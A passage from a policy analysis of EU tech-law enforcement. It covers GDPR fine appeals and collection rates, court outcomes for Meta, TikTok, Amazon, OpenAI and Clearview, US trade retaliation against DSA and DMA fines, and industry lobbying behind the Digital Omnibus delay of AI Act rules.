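The ICO publicly confirmed the fines it first proposed because the companies were disclosing them to investors. People then compared the final fines with numbers that the regulator had not yet had to defend. The AI Office can avoid this mistake by following the Commission's usual practice in competition cases and naming no sum in its preliminary findings.

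### Money imposed and money collected

By 20 April 2026, Ireland's regulator had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. Organisations had paid 21 of the 35 fines listed. Meta's €17 million payment made up 85% of the money collected, and most of the rest came from public bodies, banks and small organisations. Companies have appealed against all ten fines larger than €17 million. The total imposed had grown by September, but The Irish Times still put the amount paid at barely €20 million. Google challenged its €403 million fine in November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

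Irish law causes much of this gap. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops the regulator from collecting anything until the court has ruled. Meta's €1.2 billion fine is three and a half years old. At the 8% discount rate in the earlier worked example, that delay is worth about €280 million to the company, unless a court adds interest. A company in that position has a reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. France does not offer the same advantage, because an appeal against a CNIL fine does not suspend payment.

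Some companies drop their appeals and agree to pay, as TikTok did in September 2026 over a £12.7 million UK fine from 2023, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).

A fined company and its government react to the full amount on the day a fine is announced, but the payment and the legal precedent arrive years later, if at all. A regulator that fines early therefore faces opposition at once and has little to show its supporters in the meantime.

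### Amazon and the proof of fault

France's €50 million fine on Google was the first large GDPR fine to go through a full appeal, and it survived. Google argued that the Irish regulator should have handled the case and that the amount was disproportionate. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected both arguments in June 2020, only 17 months after the fine. In January 2022 the court also upheld the CNIL's €100 million cookie fine.

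Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, opened an investigation into Amazon in 2019 and fined it €746 million in July 2021 over targeted advertising (Paperjam, *CNPD decision against Amazon overturned*, 2026). A court upheld the fine in 2025, but the Administrative Court annulled it on appeal on 12 March 2026. According to the CNPD (2026), the judges still confirmed its main findings that Amazon had no valid legal basis for the advertising and had told users too little about it.

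For now, Amazon does not have to pay the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, imposed in 2021 (PPC Land, *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746M GDPR fine*, 2026). In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a data protection authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. The CNPD had not analysed Amazon's fault, so the Administrative Court sent the question back to it, and the CNPD can still impose a new fine. Amazon had already complied with the CNPD's order to change its advertising practices before the hearing, so the order achieved its purpose without Amazon paying the fine.

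The AI Office knows it has to prove intent or negligence, but it can't know what else the courts will require by the time they hear an appeal. This risk is greater for an early fine than a later one, since investigators have fewer rulings to guide them. Waiting does not remove the risk, because courts can only clarify the AI Act once somebody brings a case.

### TikTok, WhatsApp and Meta in the Irish courts

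TikTok's €530 million fine shows how a regulator can prove a breach and still have to redo part of its decision. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld both findings against the company over its transfers of Europeans' data to China, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). The court also found that the regulator had erred by refusing to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and by dismissing TikTok's new privacy measures without explaining why. It therefore cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them.

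The amount of TikTok's EUR 530 million GDPR fine now depends on the EU's Court of Justice. On 29 July the High Court referred four questions to that court about how regulators should set GDPR fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

TikTok also continued its data transfers. The regulator had ordered the company to suspend them, but the High Court put that order on hold in November 2025. The Supreme Court left the hold in place the following April, according to Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated*. Product restrictions may work faster than fines, but companies can also delay them by challenging them in court.

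In the TikTok case, the Irish court held that the regulator could examine whether the company's assessment of its data transfers was adequate, rejecting TikTok's argument that it only needed to satisfy itself that the data was safe. A gap in the assessment was enough to prove a breach, so the regulator did not have to study Chinese law itself. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could fault a provider's risk assessment without proving that the model is dangerous. The ruling concerns the GDPR and does not bind the EU courts on the AI Act, but the AI Office could reasonably borrow the argument.

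Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, and five years later the EU courts have still not decided whether the company broke the law. The dispute so far has been about where WhatsApp can sue. WhatsApp challenged the European Data Protection Board's binding decision, which had led Ireland to raise the fine, in the EU courts. The General Court, the lower of the two, dismissed the action as inadmissible in 2022. In February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling and sent the case back to the General Court (*WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026). WhatsApp welcomed the judgment and called the Board an "unelected authority" (The Irish Times, *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine*, 2026).

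One unresolved legal question can also delay several fines. Meta asked the High Court to postpone its appeal against a €265 million fine until the WhatsApp ruling, according to Echo Live's *Meta challenge over €265m fines will not be heard*. Meta also argues in that case that the Irish constitution allows only courts to impose such large penalties.

The scope of an appeal is unsettled too. In LinkedIn's challenge to its €310 million fine, the High Court held that this type of appeal covers only the fine, not the finding of a breach (Irish Legal News, *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*). Both sides have appealed directly to the Supreme Court, according to an October report by Colliander (2026), *Linkedins 3,5 miljardersböter prövas direkt i högsta instans*.

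The regulator's clearest gain came in a case that Meta brought before any fine was imposed. Meta challenged a draft decision, based on one person's complaint, that could lead to a fine of up to €430 million. In May 2026 the High Court rejected every ground of the challenge, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The court held that an inquiry into one complaint can lead to orders about how the company treats everybody's data. Unless a higher court disagrees, the regulator can rely on that reading in every later complaint.

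### OpenAI in Italy

Italy's case against OpenAI is the main example of a GDPR fine on a frontier model provider. It began with a data breach on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that took ChatGPT offline, and its investigation continued after the service returned.

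In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the main finding, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also alleged that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach, written a poor privacy policy and lacked age checks. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, it also alleged that OpenAI had not run an information campaign ordered earlier. The Garante reduced the fine because OpenAI cooperated, and ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period.

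The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, including the campaign. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court considered only the first. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the result was that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the investigation began, so any national authority could act. By the time of the decision, OpenAI had made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's authority had become its lead regulator. The Garante had passed the file to Ireland for any continuing breaches but believed it could still punish the old ones.

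The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, which is the question that matters most to AI companies. It also suggests that a company can launch a product in Europe and choose its regulator afterwards, while an investigation is under way. Italian law allows a further appeal only on points of law.

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, has continued to fine AI companies. It fined the developer of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, and Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI, criticita' protezione dati e minori*. The Garante has also announced an €805 million fine against Meta over Facebook. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so it is likely to use OpenAI's argument unless the Garante relied on rules outside the one-stop-shop.

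No court could annul an AI Act fine for the same reason, because only the Commission supervises GPAI models. But the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing is also a threshold question. If OpenAI won that dispute, the judges would not have to decide whether its precautions were good enough.

### Clearview AI, which has not paid

Clearview AI, an American company with no office in the EU, collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored an order that carried a daily penalty. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid none of this. It says EU law does not apply to it, and European authorities have no practical way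 to reach its American assets. The Dutch authority has considered holding its directors personally responsible.

The UK fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because the company served only foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that UK law did apply and sent the case back.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't ignore a fine in this way because they have European offices and customers, but a developer from outside Europe that publishes its model for anyone to download could. It may have to appoint a representative in the EU, but that does not place any assets there. An order to withdraw the model would not delete copies already downloaded.

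### Where the main fines stand

The years in the table run from the announcement to the final result, or to December 2026 if the case is still open.

| Fine | Amount | Years to a final ruling | Result | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, France | €50 million | 1.4 | Upheld | Due despite the appeal |
| British Airways, UK | £183 million proposed, £20 million imposed | 1.3, without a court case | Cut by the regulator | Payable, no appeal |
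| Marriott, UK | £99 million proposed, £18.4 million imposed | 1.3, without a court case | Cut by the regulator | Payable, no appeal |
| Amazon, Luxembourg | €746 million | 4.6 | Annulled, back with the regulator | No |
| WhatsApp, Ireland | €225 million | 5.3, still open | Back in the General Court | No |
| Meta, Ireland (data transfers) | €1.2 billion | 3.5, still open | Under appeal | No |
| LinkedIn, Ireland | €310 million | 2.1, still open | Before the Supreme Court | No |
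| TikTok, Ireland (data transfers) | €530 million | 1.6, still open | Breaches upheld, questions on the fine sent to the EU court | No |
| TikTok, UK | £12.7 million | 3.5 | Appeal dropped | Agreed to pay |
| OpenAI, Italy | €15 million | 1.2 | Annulled, further appeal possible | No |
| Clearview AI, four EU countries | €90.5 million | No final ruling on record | Company does not recognise the fines | No |

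Courts have ruled on too few of these fines to give a meaningful success rate, so the 70% chance of surviving an appeal in the earlier worked example remains an assumption. The judges did not find that the companies' conduct was lawful in either of the two annulments.

### Who reviews a fine under the AI Act

A provider fined under Article 101 of the EU AI Act would have about two months to challenge the Commission's decision in the General Court. The losing side could then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so the General Court could change the amount itself, whereas Luxembourg's national court had to send Amazon's fine back to the regulator.

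Ireland's 0.5% collection rate is a poor guide to how much the Commission would collect. Challenging a fine in the EU courts does not suspend it, so the company has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If the company wins, the Commission returns the money with interest. National courts in every member state must enforce the decision. A provider would therefore gain much less from delay than Meta gains in Ireland.

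A frontier model provider that challenged a large fine in court would gain years of uncertainty over whether the fine would stand. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice gave the final ruling in September 2024. If the Commission fined a provider at the end of 2027 and the case took as long, the final ruling would come in early 2035. By then the provider would have replaced the model many times, and legislators might have amended the AI Act. Intel's case took even longer. The Commission fined it €1.06 billion in 2009, the General Court upheld the fine in 2014 but annulled it in 2022, and the Commission lost its last appeal over the fine in 2024.

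The AI Office has a better chance of keeping its orders in force during a court challenge than the Irish regulator had against TikTok. The General Court can suspend an order to restrict a model while it hears the case, but the company must show serious harm that money could not repair later, and lost sales alone rarely qualify.

How closely EU courts would review the Commission's decision depends on the type of dispute. They usually give the Commission some discretion on complex technical judgements, while checking that its facts are accurate and its evidence supports the conclusion, but they decide for themselves what a law means. A case about the quality of a risk assessment would be technically harder for the AI Office to prepare than one about whether the AI Act covers testing, but the second would depend entirely on legal interpretation, where the Commission gets no deference.

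In 2021 the Commission began to review company mergers that were too small to meet EU or national thresholds, based on a new reading of an old article of the EU merger regulation. It fined the gene-sequencing company Illumina €432 million for completing its purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail during such a review. In September 2024 the Court of Justice rejected the new reading. The Commission withdrew its decisions in the case, including the fine, and lost the power it had claimed to review other such mergers. A court defeat on the research exemption could likewise take away its power to supervise models before release.

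A court win would also have a wider effect than one under the GDPR, where a national ruling settles the point in one country. The EU courts' interpretation of the AI Act would apply to every provider and every member state.

The Commission can limit its risk on a new legal question by keeping the fine small. In 2014 it found that Motorola had abused its market position by seeking a court ban on Apple products over a patent. It imposed no fine, because no EU court had ruled on the issue and national courts disagreed. Article 101 gives the Commission no clear way to declare a breach without a fine, but a modest fine would put the legal question to the judges and give the company's government less to protest about. If it won, the Commission could fine the next provider heavily and prove negligence more easily. But campaigners who already suspect the AI Office of timidity would have to accept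 a small fine and then wait years to learn whether it was worth it.

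## Trade threats and sanctions in answer to fines on American companies

A foreign government can react to a fine the same day, years before courts finish reviewing it. The United States answered two recent EU fines on American companies by threatening trade measures, and after one of the fines it also barred five Europeans from entering the country. The Commission imposed both fines under laws other than the AI Act, but it would also impose any fine on a frontier model provider, and would face the same US government.

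### X and the visa bans

In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, under the DSA. Two years later, on 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under that law. It found three breaches, all of transparency rules:

- X sold its blue checkmark, which had once shown that the company had verified an account, to anyone who paid, so users could no longer tell whether an account was genuine (€45 million).
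- Its public archive of advertisements left out basic information, such as who had paid for them (€35 million).
- It obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data (€40 million).

The fine did not concern which posts X allows, and a separate part of the investigation, about illegal content, stayed open. American politicians still attacked the fine as censorship. Vice-President JD Vance did so the day before the decision, based on rumours, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people.

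Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, made a narrower complaint five days after the fine. He pointed out that the July 2025 EU–US trade deal contains a promise not to discriminate against American digital companies, according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The following week his office (the USTR) threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named European companies that sell services in the United States, including DHL, Siemens, Spotify, SAP and Mistral, as TechInformed reported. Mistral is also a GPAI provider, so American retaliation for a fine on OpenAI could harm a European company that the AI Office supervises.

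On 23 December the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. None of the five had made the decision to fine X. The best known, Thierry Breton, had overseen the DSA as a commissioner but left the Commission more than a year before the fine. The other four worked for campaign groups that study online hatred and disinformation.

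Unlike tariffs, visa bans target individuals, and they could matter more for AI than for social media. The AI Office relies on outside experts on its Scientific Panel, and many AI researchers depend on American conferences, collaborators and employers. Banning one or two panel members would be very easy for the US government and might make other experts reluctant to serve.

In January 2026, a month after the visa bans, the Commission opened another DSA investigation of X, over sexualised images that people made with its chatbot Grok. X challenged the €120 million fine in the General Court in February, alleging procedural errors and a misreading of the law.

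### Google and the announced trade investigation

On 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Office's powers began, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The total included €460 million for favouring its own services, such as hotel and shopping results, in its search engine, and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its app store.

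The fine equalled 0.22% of Google's annual turnover, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026). The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10%. The Commission also gave Google 60 days to change its practices, after which it could charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Based on Euronews' percentage, that is up to about €55 million a day. At that rate, the total would exceed the fine in 17 days.

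President Trump announced the next day that the United States would immediately open a trade investigation. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the EU's penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The Commission has not publicly reversed any of them. Its spokesperson welcomed what she saw as an opening for talks and promised to preserve the EU's regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). A 2023 EU law allows countermeasures against economic coercion, but the EU offered dialogue instead.

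Trump's post did not legally open an investigation. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States act against foreign practices that it finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and that burden American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any trade agreement, so the USTR does not need a ruling from an international body. According to TrendForce (2026), it must first publish a notice, define the scope of the case and collect comments, and it usually holds a hearing. It then decides whether the practice qualifies and which measures to impose.

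The case against the EU was not on the USTR's official list on 27 July, according to Brandsit's *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (2026). No notice, call for comments or hearing appears to have followed by early December. Trump had made a similar threat on 5 September 2025, according to Fortnam's *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (2025). The Commission had fined Google about $3.5 billion in an antitrust case earlier that day.

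A formal case would still be a serious threat because the United States follows through on them. Biofuels Digest's *USTR opens public comment period on proposed actions against Brazil* (2026) reports that it opened one against Brazil in July 2025, partly over digital trade, and that the USTR ruled against Brazil the following June. These investigations usually have to finish within 12 months, but the administration can move much faster. It opened broad Section 301 cases in March 2026, and by 24 July it had new tariffs in force on more than 60 trading partners, including the EU, over goods made with forced labour.

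### Who pays for a tariff

American importers, not the fined company, pay a tariff at the border. They pass part of the cost on to customers and part back to European exporters, who either cut their prices or sell less. Section 301 also lets the USTR choose goods from any sector, even one unrelated to the dispute. A trade specialist interviewed in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) considers this the law's most damaging feature, because European exporters unconnected with technology could bear the cost of tech enforcement.

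The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would raise about €5.3 billion a year if trade stayed the same. The table shows how small a tariff would raise as much as each fine.

| Fine | Amount | Extra tariff that would raise as much in one year |
|---|---|---|
| X, 2025 | €120 million | 0.02 percentage points |
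| Google, 2026 | €890 million | 0.17 percentage points |
| Maximum AI Act fine on the €50 billion company in the earlier example | €1.5 billion | 0.28 percentage points |
| Maximum AI Act fine on Alphabet | €9 billion | 1.7 percentage points |

A government that wants to protect its companies can threaten tariffs worth far more than the EU could collect from them in fines. Its own importers and consumers would bear some of the cost, which limits how long it can keep a tariff in place. But the threat alone gives European exporters a reason to want gentler enforcement.

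American politicians have chosen targets with political influence in Europe. Two days before the Google fine became public, 25 Republican members of Congress asked Trump to act against EU tech rules and named Nokia, Axel Springer, Volkswagen, BMW, Ikea and Airbus as possible targets. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, had argued for a Section 301 case in June, and ITIF (2026) listed luxury goods and vehicles as possible targets. Car makers have close ties to the German government, and Airbus has close ties to several governments. It is not publicly known whether any of these companies has privately asked the Commission to be lenient with Google.

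### The trade deal

The 2025 agreement, which Trump and von der Leyen reached at Turnberry in Scotland, caps US tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer said that the Google fine put the stability of the trade relationship at risk and that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire."

The trade deal survived the dispute over the Google fine. The forced-labour tariffs came in the same week as the fine, but the administration had been preparing them for months to replace expiring ones, and the Commission accepted them because they stayed under the deal's 15% cap. On 25 November the Commission was still calling on the United States to respect that cap, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*. By then the dispute was about American claims that European industry produces too much,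 not about Google.

Some American breaches of the deal came before the Google fine, so the fine can hardly have caused them. In March, four months before the fine, the Commission estimated that 7% of EU exports already faced tariffs above the cap, as Kroet reported.

The European Parliament approved the Turnberry deal in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151, according to Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*. Steptoe reports that Parliament attached conditions under which the EU's side of the deal expires in December 2029 and can be suspended if the United States has not delivered its part by the end of 2026. Digital rules are likely to come up again whenever the two sides renegotiate. The German Marshall Fund's *What Mini Trade Deals Tell Us About the Future of US-EU Trade* examined more than 120 transatlantic agreements and found that deals meant to manage entrenched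 regulatory differences were more likely to need amending or replacing.

### Did the threats weaken the laws?

So far, retaliation over fines has not killed the DSA or the DMA. No amendment to either law appears to have followed the fines, and the Commission has continued to use both. This differs from the strong version of the warning against early fines, which is that a large fine brings retaliation and retaliation kills the law.

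Digital services taxes, which several countries levy on the revenue of large online companies, have faced similar pressure for longer. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019. The first Trump administration used Section 301 against such taxes and then struck a deal that avoided tariffs, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). France still had its tax in July 2026, a month after Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine. Canada gave in and agreed to drop its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and one day before the first payments were due.

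Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth, so dependence on the American market probably explains much of the difference. Canada also had no record of enforcing its tax to defend. A government can therefore drop a law under a trade threat before collecting anything under it, so a gentle start does not guarantee that a law will survive.

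Trade pressure affected when the Commission used its powers. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič openly favoured postponing the 2025 antitrust fine on Google because he feared it would derail negotiations with Washington, according to Euronews. The Commission imposed the fine that September but announced it quietly. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, took no questions from journalists, and the Commission blamed a scheduling conflict that its records did not show. The Financial Times had reported in July 2025 that the Commission was also holding back its decision on X while the trade talks continued.

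In the same September week, the French data protection authority announced its own €325 million fine on Google. That authority is independent and has no responsibility for trade policy. The Commission's decisions, including any fine under the AI Act, need the commissioners' collective agreement, including that of the commissioner who negotiates with Washington.

The DMA allows a cleaner comparison, because the Commission opened investigations of Apple, Meta and Google under it on the same day, 25 March 2024. The law sets a target of 12 months. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million after 13 months, but took 28 months for Google. The extra 15 months cover the negotiation of the trade deal and most of its ratification, which fits the suspicion that the delay was political. But the Google case was also harder, because hotels, airlines and comparison sites wanted conflicting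 changes to the search page, and Google kept offering new versions.

It is less clear whether trade threats made fines smaller. The three DMA fines came to between 0.1% and 0.2% of each company's worldwide turnover, and the largest was the most recent. The Commission imposed all three after Trump returned to office, so there is no earlier DMA fine to compare them with. It may have kept them low because it feared US retaliation or because it was cautious with a new law.

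European critics think the Commission acted out of fear. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared the Google fine to a fare-dodging penalty that costs less than the ticket. Members from several parties had written to von der Leyen asking for faster action against Google. Critics also object to the "digital dialogue" that the Commission and the US government started shortly before the fine, because they think it gives Washington a privileged channel for lobbying against EU rules. The Commission told American officials in advance that the investigation was about to end.

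The Commission replies that the DMA is meant to change companies' behaviour, not to produce large fines, and that it applies the law regardless of nationality. Three days before fining Google, it fined the Chinese-owned shopping site AliExpress €550 million under the DSA. The AliExpress fine is decent evidence against the charge that the Commission fines only American companies, but it did not change the reaction in Washington.

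If the Commission did hold back, it got little in return. Its quiet announcement of the Google antitrust fine in September 2025 did not prevent Trump's threat. The X fine was only about a twenty-fifth as large, but it still led to visa bans. A small first fine on a frontier model provider would limit what the Commission could lose in court, but it might not soften the American response.

### Hostility that came before the fines

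American officials objected to these laws before the Commission fined anyone under them. In February 2025 the White House announced that it would scrutinise the DMA and the DSA, as Skadden noted. The Commission issued its first DMA fines two months later and its first DSA fine in December.

The Section 301 case also predates the fine that supposedly provoked it. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the administration was preparing one (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). In April 2026 Greer told Congress that he had potential Section 301 actions "in draft" and wanted to see "outcomes" from the EU and other governments (The Korea Times, 2026). *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the July letter from the 25 members of Congress targeted the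 laws themselves, not one decision.

The administration also had its own reasons to look for grounds for tariffs. After the Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs, officials came close to admitting that they wanted to rebuild them under other laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In 2026 the administration cited fines as grounds for tariffs, but it also cited forced labour and overcapacity.

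The fines still affected the timing. Trump made his threats of September 2025 and July 2026 within a day of a fine, and the USTR named its European targets less than two weeks after the fine on X. Unlike a request for information, a fine gives politicians a sum of money and an American victim to talk about. If the Commission had fined nobody, Washington would probably have continued its campaign against the laws but had fewer occasions to escalate it.

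The next confrontation may be close, because the expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open just as the trade deal's end-of-2026 condition falls due. That timing will give anyone in the Commission who wants to protect the deal an argument for waiting. Waiting would postpone a confrontation, but the president can still use Section 301 after the November elections, and nothing in the past two years suggests that the USTR would drop its objections in return for a delay.

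## Industry campaigns to delay, narrow or override the rules

Companies and then American officials opposed the EU's tech laws before the Commission had fined anyone under them. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems before any company had paid a fine for breaking the Act. Three US states have passed frontier AI laws with far smaller fines, which allow a test of whether milder laws meet less opposition.

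### How companies organise

The companies that campaigned against the AI Act mostly asked for more time or fewer duties rather than repeal. Their methods depend on the stage a law has reached. While a bill is pending, trade associations lobby legislators, or a governor who can veto it. Once it has passed, companies can write open letters, challenge it in court, or refuse to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did, so that the regulator can't present the code as an industry-wide standard. They can also appeal to a higher level of government, which for an American company means asking Washington to put pressure on Brussels or overrule a state.

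LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) describes how Meta combined several of these methods. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, delivered a report on European competitiveness that singled out data protection law and the AI Act. Less than two weeks later, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European business. At least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said the company would seek Trump's help whenever it felt EU regulation discriminated against it. LobbyControl is a German group that campaigns against corporate influence, so it has an interest in choosing striking examples.

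The 23 biggest spenders in the technology industry declare €73 million a year for lobbying the EU institutions, according to LobbyControl. That is 58% more than in 2020, and more than the biggest spenders in finance or energy declare. Meta declares over €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. The digital industry as a whole declares €151 million a year, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). Companies report these figures themselves, and LobbyControl found at least 16 entries in the EU register that looked implausibly high. In the United States, the top technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $26 million, more than any other company in any industry.

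These sums are small compared with what a law can cost a company. The provider in the earlier example had an expected loss of €143 million from a fine, so a year of lobbying at Meta's level would pay for itself if it cut that loss by 7%. Lobbying can also reduce compliance costs, which law-abiding companies pay even if the regulator never fines anyone.

### From "stop the clock" to the Digital Omnibus

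Some EU governments asked for a delay to the EU AI Act before European industry did so publicly. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That month the Commission said it was open to pausing the law if the tools for complying with it were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

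On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies wrote to von der Leyen asking for a "two-year clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the GPAI duties, due a month after the letter (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The signatories included ASML, Siemens and Mistral. Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz also signed (RCR Wireless News, *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*). Until then, most of the lobbying against the Act had come from large American technology companies (heise online, *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*). Google and others had separately asked for a grace period on the Code of Practice.

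The Commission first ruled out a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Kroet reported in late October that the Commission still denied any plan to pause the rules. A few weeks later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus.

The Commission proposed a delay to the high-risk rules that depended on when the technical standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. They had to act quickly because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June.

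| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
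| GPAI duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Powers to investigate and fine GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The signatories of the July letter had asked for a 24-month delay. They got 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, 12 months for systems built into products, and no delay for GPAI models.

Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office supervises AI systems that providers build on their own models, as well as AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalties for all these systems, but not for the models themselves.

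One amendment may have helped companies that refuse to sign codes. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, giving it "general validity" across the EU. Legislators removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. This removed any risk that general validity posed to companies like Meta, though it was never clear what it would have meant for them.

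Reopening the Act also let legislators strengthen it. After a scandal over Grok, they added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Many members who disliked the delay may have abstained instead of voting against the package because of this ban, though the vote count alone can't establish that.

### The data protection half

A separate Digital Omnibus proposal to amend the GDPR has moved much more slowly. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that it would not always include information that could be used to identify someone. Organisations could then have handled some of that information without following the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member states opposed the change from February 2026. On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current definition.

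The Council did accept changes that would help AI developers. Its position allows some use of sensitive data for training models, with safeguards, and clarifies the legal basis for training on personal data. The German site netzpolitik.org headlined its article *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), or "more AI training, less data protection". Italy's regulator had fined OpenAI over that legal basis, but a court annulled the fine without ruling on the issue, so legislators may now settle it before any court does.

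The Council would also drop the consent requirement for some cookies, such as those that measure a site's audience. France has imposed several of its largest fines over cookies, so companies that paid them would welcome the change. But many users dislike consent banners too, and the Commission cites "consent fatigue" as a reason for the reform.

Parliament has yet to agree a position, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. Parliament's own talks have paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments members tabled on the GDPR and the cookie rules.

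So far, legislators have changed the AI Act, which has led to no fines, faster than the GDPR, which has led to more than €7 billion in fines. If fines were the main reason legislators weaken laws, the reverse would be more likely. The comparison is imperfect, because the August deadline forced legislators to decide on the AI Act, while nothing forces them to decide on the GDPR. The GDPR also has the support of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and experienced national authorities.

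### Why legislators delayed the AI Act

Fear of fines poorly explains why legislators delayed the high-risk rules but kept the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. When the Commission proposed the delay, the most important approaching fines were those on GPAI providers, less than nine months away, and legislators left the power to impose them intact.

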